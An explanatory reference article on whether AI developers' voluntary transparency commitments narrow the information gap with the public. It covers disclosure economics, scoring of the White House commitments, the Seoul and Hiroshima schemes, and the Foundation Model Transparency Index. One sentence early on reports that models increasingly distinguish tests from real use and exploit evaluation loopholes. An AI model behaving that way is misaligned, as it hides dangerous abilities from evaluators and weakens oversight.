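# Voluntary AI transparency commitments: do published disclosures reduce the information gap between developers and the public?

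## What developers promise to publish, and when a disclosure informs anyone

Voluntary AI transparency commitments are companies' public promises to publish information about the artificial intelligence (AI) models they build. No law requires a company to make or keep these promises. Most come from frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models are among the most capable of their time. Some developers gave their promises to governments, and others simply announced them. Developers usually publish the information in a system card or a safety framework. A system card, which some companies call a "model card", accompanies a model and describes its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a stated danger level.

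Publishing safety frameworks has become more common. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), mandated by the governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023, counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. According to the report, most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements.

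A disclosure informs readers when it narrows the information gap, the difference between what a developer knows about its model and what people outside the company can find out. Publishing more does not necessarily narrow that gap. A developer can publish two hundred pages without telling a customer, a novelist or a minister anything new about the point that concerns them.

### What the developer knows

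Training data is the largest item. A developer knows, or could find out, which websites, books and code repositories it collected, what it licensed and from whom, what it filtered out, and how much of the text other models generated. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the vendors, the contracts behind the data, and the pay of the people who labelled it. Outsiders can recover very little of this from the finished model. A model can memorise a text without reproducing it, so failing to get a novel out of a chatbot doesn't show that the novel was absent from the training set. Querying the model also can't show whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether a company reported its labellers' wages truthfully.

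Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a rough guide to a model's scale and cost, and some laws base developers' duties on it. The developer can calculate it from its own logs, while everyone else has to estimate it from hints about the hardware and the length of the training run.

Model versions are a more mundane matter, but they affect more people. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, while an alias is a name that the provider can point to a different version at any time. The developer knows which snapshot answered a request, but a user who sees only the alias may not know that the version changed.

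A developer also knows which risk tests it ran, how hard its staff tried to draw a dangerous ability out of the model, what happened in runs left out of the system card, and how close the model came to a risk threshold (the level of dangerous ability at which the safety framework requires extra safeguards or a halt). But the developer's own knowledge is incomplete. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A developer that published everything it knew would close the information gap, but both it and the public might still be unaware of such an ability.

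Some developers release open weights, meaning they publish the model's trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. People who download the file can be sure they are running the same version each time, because their copy does not change when the developer updates the model. But the file contains no training data, no record of what the developer filtered out and no test results. Shen and colleagues' argument about the difficulty of inferring training data from a finished model also applies to downloaded models.

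The public consists of groups that want different things, so a disclosure that satisfies one group can be useless to another.

| Outsider | A question this outsider needs answered | What the developer would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| User | Will my conversations become training data? | Whether and how it trains on user conversations |
| Business customer | How long will the version inside my product stay available and unchanged? | The snapshot's identity and its retirement date |
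| Researcher | Did the model see this test's questions during training? | The train-test overlap, the share of the questions already in the training data |
| Copyright holder | Is my book in the training data? | A yes or no for a named work |
| Journalist | Did the company run the promised tests before it released the model? | A list of the tests, with dates |
| Government | Could the model help someone carry out a serious attack, and what stands in the way? | Full results of the risk tests and of attempts to break the safeguards |

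The copyright holder's row shows how easily a disclosure can fail to answer a reader's question. Shen and colleagues separate documentation, which describes a dataset and how the developer acquired it, from access, which lets an outsider examine the data in some form. Access ranges from learning whether a given document is in the set, to seeing part of the set, to seeing all of it. The novelist is asking for the lowest level of access. A summary that lists "books" among the sources is documentation, so even if it is accurate, she cannot learn from it whether her own book is in the set.

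### Promises, laws and private reports

The main voluntary schemes of 2023 to 2025 were these:

- July 2023: seven companies make commitments to the White House, among them to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.
- October 2023: the G7 governments issue the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which includes public reporting.
- May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promise to publish safety frameworks.
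- February 2025: the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opens a common questionnaire on the G7 code and publishes the companies' answers.
- July 2025: the European Commission publishes a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign as a way of showing that they comply with the EU AI Act.

The last of these is only partly voluntary. Nobody has to sign the code, but the duties behind it are legally binding. Much of the documentation it describes goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model, and developers don't have to make it public.

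Unlike a voluntary promise, a legal disclosure requirement does not let the company choose the subject. According to Shen and colleagues, California's AB 2013 requires developers to post high-level summaries of the datasets behind their generative AI systems. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose a summary of their training data. Companies may still have a good deal of room under the law to decide how much to say.

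Developers can also disclose information privately to a government, either voluntarily or because they are required to. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Officials may learn a great deal from these tests, but the information gap stays just as wide for the user, the novelist and the journalist unless somebody publishes the results.

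Economists who study consumer markets have already studied all of these arrangements. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research on hospitals, schools and bond ratings. It counts a seller's statement about its own product as quality disclosure only if someone else can verify it, and classes other statements with marketing. That standard would be hard for most AI publications to meet. The review also describes outside raters, some of which depend on data from sellers while others use public information. The best-known rater in AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), led by Stanford researchers, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose.

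### Why a seller might disclose without a law

There is a respectable argument that none of these rules should be necessary. It starts from the lemons problem, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad, so every product sells at the same price and sellers of bad ones have a strong reason to keep quiet about quality. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that under certain conditions buyers can infer from a seller's silence that its product is bad.

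His example is a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers infer that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. If he says "at least six", they infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the worst case consistent with any vague statement, and the seller can foresee this, so he tells them the number.

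A seller's statement leaves open a set of possible qualities. If lying is banned, that set must include the true quality, and saying nothing leaves every quality open. If two sellers, one better than the other, made the same statement, buyers could not tell them apart and would pay less than the better product is worth. The better seller could get the full price by stating its exact quality, so a seller out for profit would do that instead. Grossman stressed that this argument holds even for a monopolist whom buyers have never dealt with before and never will again. Such a seller has the most to gain by misleading people because it has no reputation to protect and no rival to fear.

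Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a model of a salesman who may withhold any fact about his product but may not misreport one. The buyer's best response is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", the assumption that whatever the salesman withholds is bad for the product. The salesman's best strategy with such a buyer is to disclose everything.

In a simple example, four firms sell products with qualities of 90, 70, 50 and 10. Firms can disclose their quality for free but cannot lie about it, and buyers value each silent firm's product at the average quality of all the silent firms' products.

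| Firms still silent | Value buyers put on a silent firm | Best silent firm | What it gets by speaking, if speaking is free | What it gets if speaking costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 10 | 55 | 90 | 90 | 65 |
| 70, 50, 10 | 43.3 | 70 | 70 | 45 |
| 50, 10 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −15 |

When all four firms stay silent, buyers value each at the average, 55. The firm worth 90 gains 35 by disclosing its value, so it does. The average of the silent firms then falls to 43.3, so the firm worth 70 also gains by disclosing. The remaining two are worth 30 on average, so the firm worth 50 discloses too. Buyers then know that the last firm is worth 10, whether or not it discloses. Economists call this process unraveling, and here it leaves every buyer fully informed without a regulator's involvement.

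### How the argument breaks

Dranove and Jin report that unraveling often fails to occur in real markets, and they give this as the reason third-party disclosure is needed. One way to explain these failures is to check which of the conditions Grossman and Milgrom assumed do not hold in those markets.

Suppose first that disclosing costs 25. The last column of the table gives the new figures. The firm at 90 still does better by disclosing, with 65 against 55, and so does the firm at 70, narrowly, with 45 against 43.3. The firm at 50 would get 25 by disclosing and 30 by staying silent, so the process stops there. Buyers continue to value the two silent firms at 30 each, although one is worth 50 and the other 10. Higher costs lead to more silence. If every firm starts out silent, the firm at 70 also stays silent at a cost of 30, and no firm discloses at a cost above 35.

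Robert Verrecchia worked out the general version in 1983. As Richarson (2001) summarises the result in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a firm facing a fixed cost of disclosure discloses only above a certain quality, and that threshold rises with the cost. A later paper of Verrecchia's, which Richarson also summarises, adds that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding a precise fact does a firm more harm. If this second finding carries over to AI risk tests, whose results are often noisy and open to argument, that imprecision makes withholding the results less harmful to developers.

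Disclosure can cost a developer money beyond the expense of writing the document. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) defines proprietary information as anything whose disclosure could change a firm's future earnings, and much of what AI developers know fits that definition. A list of copyrighted books in a training set could help the other side in a lawsuit. Competitors can use a compute figure to estimate what it takes to match the model.

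A disclosure law can fine firms that stay silent, and the same four firms give some idea of how large the fine must be. If disclosing still costs 25 and silence now brings a fine of 20, the firm at 50 discloses, since silence would leave it with 10 and disclosing leaves it with 25. The firm at 10 pays the fine. Everyone already knows that it is the worst, so it compares only the fine with the cost of disclosing, and it will not disclose until the fine exceeds 25. This assumes that someone detects the silence and collects the money. Shen and colleagues call the difference between what a law requires on paper and what anyone enforces the "enforcement gap", and they regard it as one of the main weaknesses of present rules on AI data.

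A second condition was that firms cannot lie. If they can, and buyers cannot check their claims, every firm announces 90. Buyers learn nothing from the announcements, so they ignore them and value all four firms at 55. The firm at 90 loses out, because it tells the truth and gets the same price as the firm at 10. Grossman reached this result for products whose quality is too expensive for sellers to prove. He gives the example of a doctor who declares himself "the best ulcer doctor in the world". He notes that the claim is not detailed enough to verify, because nobody has settled what "best" means. Many announcements about safe and responsible AI are also too vague to verify.

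Checking that a developer disclosed all of its training data is much harder than checking that it used the data it disclosed. Shen and colleagues explain that an outsider who receives a sample of training data can sometimes test whether the developer really used it, for instance by comparing the probability the model assigns to that text with the probability it assigns to text from elsewhere. To test whether the disclosure is complete, the outsider would have to know what else to look for. Milgrom's proof depends on a buyer who can, as he acknowledges, verify even statements like "I have reported everything I know", and no reader of a system card can do that.

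Grossman's remedy for quality that buyers can't check was the warranty. Buyers can't easily inspect a car's workmanship, but they can see when it breaks down, so a seller can promise to pay if it does. AI has a few similar arrangements. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised, within limits, to defend certain paying customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. A customer with such a promise has less need to know what was in the training data. The novelist has no contract with the company, so the promise gives her neither money nor information. People who might be harmed by an AI-assisted attack have no such contract either, so warranties seem unlikely to replace disclosure where the harm falls on third parties.

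The last condition is that buyers pay attention to what firms disclose and to which firms stay silent. If buyers rate a silent firm at 55 however many others have disclosed, a firm at 10 can pass for average indefinitely, and a firm at 50 gains nothing by disclosing. If buyers ignore this kind of quality altogether, even a firm at 90 has no reason to disclose. Milgrom noticed that his model allows such an outcome, in which the buyer ignores the salesman, the salesman says nothing useful, and neither can do better by changing course alone. He set it aside as unnatural because, he argued, no buyer would really ignore precise and relevant information. That may be true of someone buying a car, but whether it is true of someone signing up for a chatbot is an open question.

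Buyers who ignore a firm's silence are not always careless, either. Ronald Dye's 1985 paper dealt with managers who withhold information even when releasing it would not affect future earnings. One explanation that later economists took from it is that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has the information. Suppose there are eight firms, two at each of the qualities 90, 70, 50 and 10, and only one firm in each pair has tested its product. The tested firms at 90, 70 and 50 disclose their results. The tested firm at 10 stays silent, as do the four untested firms, which have nothing to report. The average quality of these five silent firms is 46, so buyers who reason correctly will value the firm that knows it is worth 10 at 46. Similarly, when an AI developer publishes no result for a given risk, outsiders cannot tell whether it ran the test and disliked the result or never ran the test.

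Readers also have limited time. Milgrom examined a version of his model in which the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer has ten test results, a reader can absorb three, and the developer shows its best three, with scores of 95, 88 and 80. A careful reader can infer that the other seven are no higher than 80, but can't tell whether they are 79 or 12. Even extreme scepticism, which forced full disclosure in the simple model, gives the reader only this upper limit.

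All of this assumes that everybody agrees on what counts as good. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, studied products with several attributes and customers who want different things, and found cases in which a firm stays silent even though disclosure is free and its product is good. In AI, a high score on a test of hacking ability may alarm a regulator but attract a firm that wants to probe its own defences, so the score is not clearly good news for the developer.

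### What this predicts for AI

The theory predicts that developers will publish facts that flatter them and are easy to release, and will hold back facts that help competitors or expose them to lawsuits. Scores on public tests of ability would appear on the day of release. Training data would be described only in broad categories, since a full list would be expensive to compile and could help competitors or invite lawsuits. Compute figures are easy to state but useful to rivals, so they would become scarce where competition is fierce. Notices of version changes take almost no effort, and developers would supply them to the extent that customers complain when they are missing. Disclosure of risk tests is the hardest to predict. A thorough report can advertise both the care a company takes and the power of its model, but a bad result followed by a release could look very damaging later.

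The prediction could turn out wrong. Cost would not fully explain what developers disclose if a developer in the middle of a lawsuit published a full list of the copyrighted works in its training data, with no law or court requiring it, or if a company volunteered its worst test results in a form that outsiders could confirm. Companies have motives that the model leaves out, including their staff's convictions and the hope of shaping a law before it passes.

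More compulsory disclosure is not necessarily better. Grossman thought that where disclosure costs little, a broad duty to disclose could do harm, because sellers afraid of lawsuits would bury the important facts in a mass of irrelevant ones. He warned readers to treat this view with "extreme caution" once disclosure becomes costly. He also conceded that a disclosure law can help when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", which fairly describes most people who use AI models.

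### Five questions

A published document can fail its readers at several points, so it helps to put the same questions to each disclosure:

1. Is the information published, where any outsider can read it?
2. Is it specific enough to answer the question of somebody in particular?
3. Can an outsider check it?
4. Did it come in time for the reader to use it?
5. Did anyone act on it?

These five questions are this reference's own. No law or standards body prescribes them, and they do not add up to a score. Most of them come from the ways the economic argument fails. A vague statement is consistent with many levels of quality, and only a very suspicious reader will assume the worst. A bad developer can make an uncheckable statement as easily as a good one can. In what follows, "self-report" means information that a developer publishes about itself and that nobody outside has checked. It may well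 be true, but a reader has only the company's word for it.

The question about timing doesn't arise in the models, where the seller always discloses before the buyer decides. In practice, a developer can publish a system card weeks after releasing the AI model, when customers have already built products on it. The last question overlaps with what Shen and colleagues call the "impact gap", the gap between disclosing information and actually changing what developers do or what the public understands. This question is also the hardest to answer, because a customer who reads a system card and quietly chooses another model leaves no public trace.

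## Promises to governments: the 2023 White House commitments and their successors

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House about how they would build and release AI models. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the promises in three pages. The table lists each promise and the average score researchers later gave the companies on it.

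| Promise | Who is to receive information | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find their faults ("red-teaming") | Nobody named | 35% |
| 2. Share information about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards | Other companies and governments | 50% |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Nobody named | 17% |
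| 4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | The company itself | 34% |
| 5. Mark AI-generated sound and pictures as such | People who hear or see them | 92% |
| 6. Report on models' abilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests | The public | 64% |
| 7. Do research on risks to society | Nobody named | 55% |
| 8. Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and support education about it | Nobody named | 35% |

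Only the sixth promise commits the companies to publish anything about their models. It requires them to report safety tests of dangerous abilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and the companies decide what is responsible. The promise does not mention training data, computing power or changes of version. A company could therefore keep it without telling a novelist whether a model was trained on her book, or a business customer what the next update will change.

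The promises also covered only some models. The July version applied to models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, so a signatory that never overtook the leaders could argue that none of its models were covered. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Both were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

### From promise to score

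The White House created no mechanism for checking whether the companies did what they said. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that some of the promises called for third-party oversight without saying who would do the auditing. The first comprehensive check came from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

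The researchers broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, and applied all 30 to all 16 companies. A company gets one point if its own publications show that it met the indicator, and zero otherwise. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis don't count. The evidence runs to 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which for Microsoft meant its own Phi-4 and not the OpenAI models it also offers.

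Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 240, so this level of agreement is respectable but far from unanimous. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises. One promise, for instance, commits companies to "protecting children" without saying what that involves.

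One indicator from the third promise shows how the scoring works. The companies promised "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" to notice employees who might steal or leak a model's weights, which would let others run the model. The program was to meet the standard they apply to their most valuable trade secrets. According to the preprint by Wang and colleagues, Anthropic gets the point because its published security standard indicates that such a program exists. Meta gets zero because it stated an intention to set one up but gave no evidence of having done so. IBM and Nvidia sell this kind of protection to customers, but they also get zero because neither clearly says that it protects its own models this way. The companies promised a "robust" program, but Anthropic earned its point by indicating that it had one, which doesn't let outsiders judge how well it works.

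### The results

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

This report uses the average of 53.3% from the paper's published results. The abstract gives 54% and the preprint 52.3%, but the difference matters little.

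Weight security also has two averages in the published paper, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference probably comes from Palantir's score. In the appendix to the preprint, Wang and colleagues give Palantir all three points on weight security by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. Five other companies earned a total of eight points out of a possible 48, or 17%, and adding Palantir's three points raises the average to 22.9%. The lower figure fits the paper's statement that 11 of the 16 companies, including Palantir, scored zero.

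The six highest scorers are the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. They average 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because membership alone earned a company two information-sharing points, worth almost seven percentage points. The companies that signed in July 2023 average 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better.

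The promise to mark AI-generated content has the highest average score by a wide margin. But half of the companies got full marks for it because they make no models that produce sound or pictures. One of them, Inflection, got four of its 11 points this way. Without those four indicators, it would have 7 points out of 26, or 27% instead of 37%. Apple does make such models and scored zero. The eight companies to which the promise applied average 83.9%, which is still higher than the average for any other promise.

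All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues say is "clearly incentivized by market forces". The economic theory of disclosure would predict this, since capabilities help sell the product. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with a government, because of their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, and only those two showed that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the text. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

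### What a zero means

A company may get a zero because it did nothing, because it kept its promise but published nothing about it, or because it published a document that the researchers didn't find. Wang and colleagues searched hundreds of documents, but they say companies often withdraw pages or place them several layers deep in their websites.

The sixth promise was to publish information, so points missed for public reporting are evidence of broken promises, not just of silence, at least on the researchers' reading of the text. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described how they tested their models against attacks but did not report the results, although the text says that public reports should include them. Only Anthropic got all seven points for public reporting. OpenAI, the highest scorer overall, missed two, one for a full account of its model's limitations and one for saying which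 uses the model suits.

A zero on weight security is much harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no point for detecting insider threats, but beside that score they cite an article headed "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The article could not earn the point because only a company's own publications count, but it suggests that OpenAI was doing something about insider threats. Companies also have a decent reason not to publish exactly how they guard the weights, since those details could help a thief.

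Asking the companies directly does not seem to help much. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories and asked what they had done about each promise. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described how the company encrypts its customers' data but did not mention who can access Amazon's own model weights. Google addressed the promises one by one. On weight security, it said that it develops, trains and stores its models on its own infrastructure, where it can apply its general security framework, and then discussed an industry coalition it had helped to start. Under information sharing, its evidence included having signed the Seoul commitments, which are another set of promises.

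Wang and colleagues accept most of this. They note that only the sixth commitment included a promise to publish, that secrecy about weights can have good reasons, and that a company may not be free to reveal what it shared with a government. They still think it fair to score public evidence, since the companies made their promises in public and say they favour transparency. One aim of the promises was to earn the public's trust, and the public cannot hold a company to a promise without seeing whether it was kept. They add that each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without making theft easier. They recommend that each signatory report what it did about each promise, for example after six months. Unlike the scores, such a report could also show what the company would have done anyway.

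This is a good argument for treating the scores as a measure of accountability, but not of security. A zero for weight security means there is no public evidence that the company kept its promise. A government worried about theft would have to find out in some other way whether the weights are safe.

A point can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for steps in the right direction even where a company's other conduct had the opposite effect. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there. Two outside assessments contradict each other on OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, reports independent researcher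 Zach Stein-Perlman's view that OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on the same promise, based on OpenAI's own 2023 announcement. The program may have changed in between, or one side may have misread its terms.

According to a whistleblower cited in the same Transformer article, OpenAI rushed internal tests of its 2024 model GPT-4o through in a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Even if this account is accurate, it would not have affected OpenAI's score, because the company's point for internal red-teaming rests on the system card of a different model, o1.

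### Seoul and Hiroshima

The next large set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments signed in Seoul, removed some of this ambiguity by committing companies to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A company that publishes nothing has not kept this promise, and anyone can check that with an online search.

The 16 signatories, as Wang and colleagues list them, came from several continents. Ten of them appear among the companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models:

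- **On METR's list:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI.
- **Not on it:** IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

Some of the six may have published a document that METR did not count as a framework, so even this simple check involves some judgement. Still, a reader learns more from a name missing here than from a score of zero on weight security. Each signatory sets its own risk thresholds, so what a reader can learn from a published framework depends on the company. In the Seoul text, the companies also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

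The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct works differently. It sets out 11 actions, and companies don't sign it as they signed the White House text. They can answer the OECD's questionnaire about it instead. The questions fall into seven groups:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages them and keeps its systems secure
- what it publishes about its systems
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
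- how it marks AI-generated content
- what safety research it pays for
- what it does for wider human interests

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) draws on answers from 20 organisations. Respondents included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and several Japanese companies, among them Fujitsu, NEC and NTT.

The Hiroshima scheme collects companies' accounts of themselves in one place, and its common questionnaire makes it easier to compare companies and notice when one has skipped a question. But the answers are self-reports that the OECD does not audit. A company can describe a careful process for testing its models that its staff do not follow, so readers have to decide for themselves whether to believe the answers.

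### A promise rewritten

Anthropic earned its point for detecting insider threats through its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. That policy also contained probably the most demanding promise any frontier developer had made, to pause development if Anthropic did not have adequate safeguards for its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans, and Risk Reports on its models.

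Anthropic's reasons concern its competitors. If a careful developer pauses while others with weaker safeguards carry on, the company argues, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. The world could then end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

The argument is serious, and a reader may well accept it. But Anthropic had competitors when it made the pledge, and a company's pledge to pause matters most when pausing would harm its competitive position. If the company will pause only when it is comfortably ahead, its pledge excludes those cases.

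Because the policy was published, anyone could compare the old version with the new one, and journalists reported the difference within days. Had Anthropic kept the policy internal, customers and governments might have gone on relying on a pledge that no longer existed. The policy's text also meets the criteria of being public, specific and open to checking better than almost anything the companies wrote about weight security.

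Anthropic changed the pledge anyway. The company had written it, and no law required the company to keep it. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks below the company's thresholds. The new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, but Anthropic sets the thresholds, and the Seoul text gives nobody the power to enforce the promise.

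## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: three editions of scoring public disclosure

Wang and colleagues scored companies on promises the companies had made. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) covers foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. It scores companies on whether they disclose what outsiders need to know, even if they never promised to publish it. The index therefore includes questions about training data, computing power and model versions, which the White House text left out.

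| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

The third edition is still the latest. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, presented that edition's results as current in October 2026. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the research team announced that the average score had fallen 17 points. Some companies published less than before, but most of the fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored.

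### From a document to a point

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts its 100 indicators into three domains. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover who uses the model, which uses the company forbids and how it handles incidents. Each indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit.

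In 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to answer all 100 questions about their flagship model, and seven did. The researchers wrote reports on six others from public documents, because leaving out companies such as Anthropic and xAI would have made the index much less useful. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined and have no 2025 score.

Two members of the team then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. The scorers in Wang and colleagues' study had agreed on only 76%. Agreement was probably higher for the index because every indicator comes with notes on what counts and a sample answer. Each company then had a week to respond to its draft scores, and many sent corrections or arranged calls.

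One upstream indicator covers the methods a developer uses to acquire its training data. Anthropic filed no report, so the researchers searched its documents and found an answer in the Claude 4 system card. Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index, quotes the passage in its *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The passage lists public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic gets the point for listing these methods. A separate indicator is for disclosing the five largest sources of licensed data, and only IBM gets that point. A company can therefore score for saying that it obtains data from third parties without naming any of them.

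A developer can score zero on an indicator because its disclosure doesn't answer the question or because it discloses nothing. Another indicator covers how users learn that a developer trains on their data, and both xAI and OpenAI score zero on it. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes xAI's privacy policy but concludes that the passage does not directly address the question. The researchers would have accepted a pop-up notice, or a link to the privacy policy that users see when they sign up. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* marks the same indicator "Not disclosed".

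### The 2025 scores

| Company | Score | Change since 2024 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
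| Alibaba | 26 | New | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Researchers |

The paper also gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one place, but only the figures in the table produce the published average.

Companies disclose least about how they build their models. On average they earned 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, or 27%, compared with 46% of the points for the model itself and 49% of the downstream points. Lawsuits and competition give developers good reasons to withhold upstream information, yet IBM earned all 34 points while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure is largely each company's choice. This conclusion may apply less to the biggest developers. IBM puts the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, and a company that spends far more on a model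 may have more secrets worth protecting.

Scores also seem to depend on who a company's customers are. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses average 68, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers average 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers average 22.5. Amazon, which scores 39, is the exception among the first four. A firm that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the model was made. The economic theory of disclosure requires buyers who pay this kind of attention.

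### How much of the fall is real

Five of the companies scored in 2024 are missing from the 2025 edition, and they had averaged more than 60. The four companies added in 2025 averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of five or six points, compared with 17 points for the overall average.

Two of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral, filed their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The average score of the seven that filed in both years fell by less than two points, although IBM and Writer rose sharply and Meta and OpenAI fell sharply.

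The indicators changed too. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers produced the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company got a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for in the later stages of training. Other indicators became easier to meet. For example, a developer now has to name only its five largest sources of each kind of data. The totals don't show how much harder the test became overall. Exame warned its readers to treat the fall in scores with care for this reason, but other coverage, such as Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), reported it as a plain decline.

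Better evidence comes from putting the same company's answers to the same question side by side.

| Company | Subject | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Training compute | 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP | Nothing |
| AI21 Labs | Energy used in training | 570,000–760,000 kWh | Nothing |
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of words) | Nothing |
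| OpenAI | Who supplied the computing power | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |
| Amazon | Changes of version | Customers get notice and time to switch | No public protocol, only a label for each model's stage of life |

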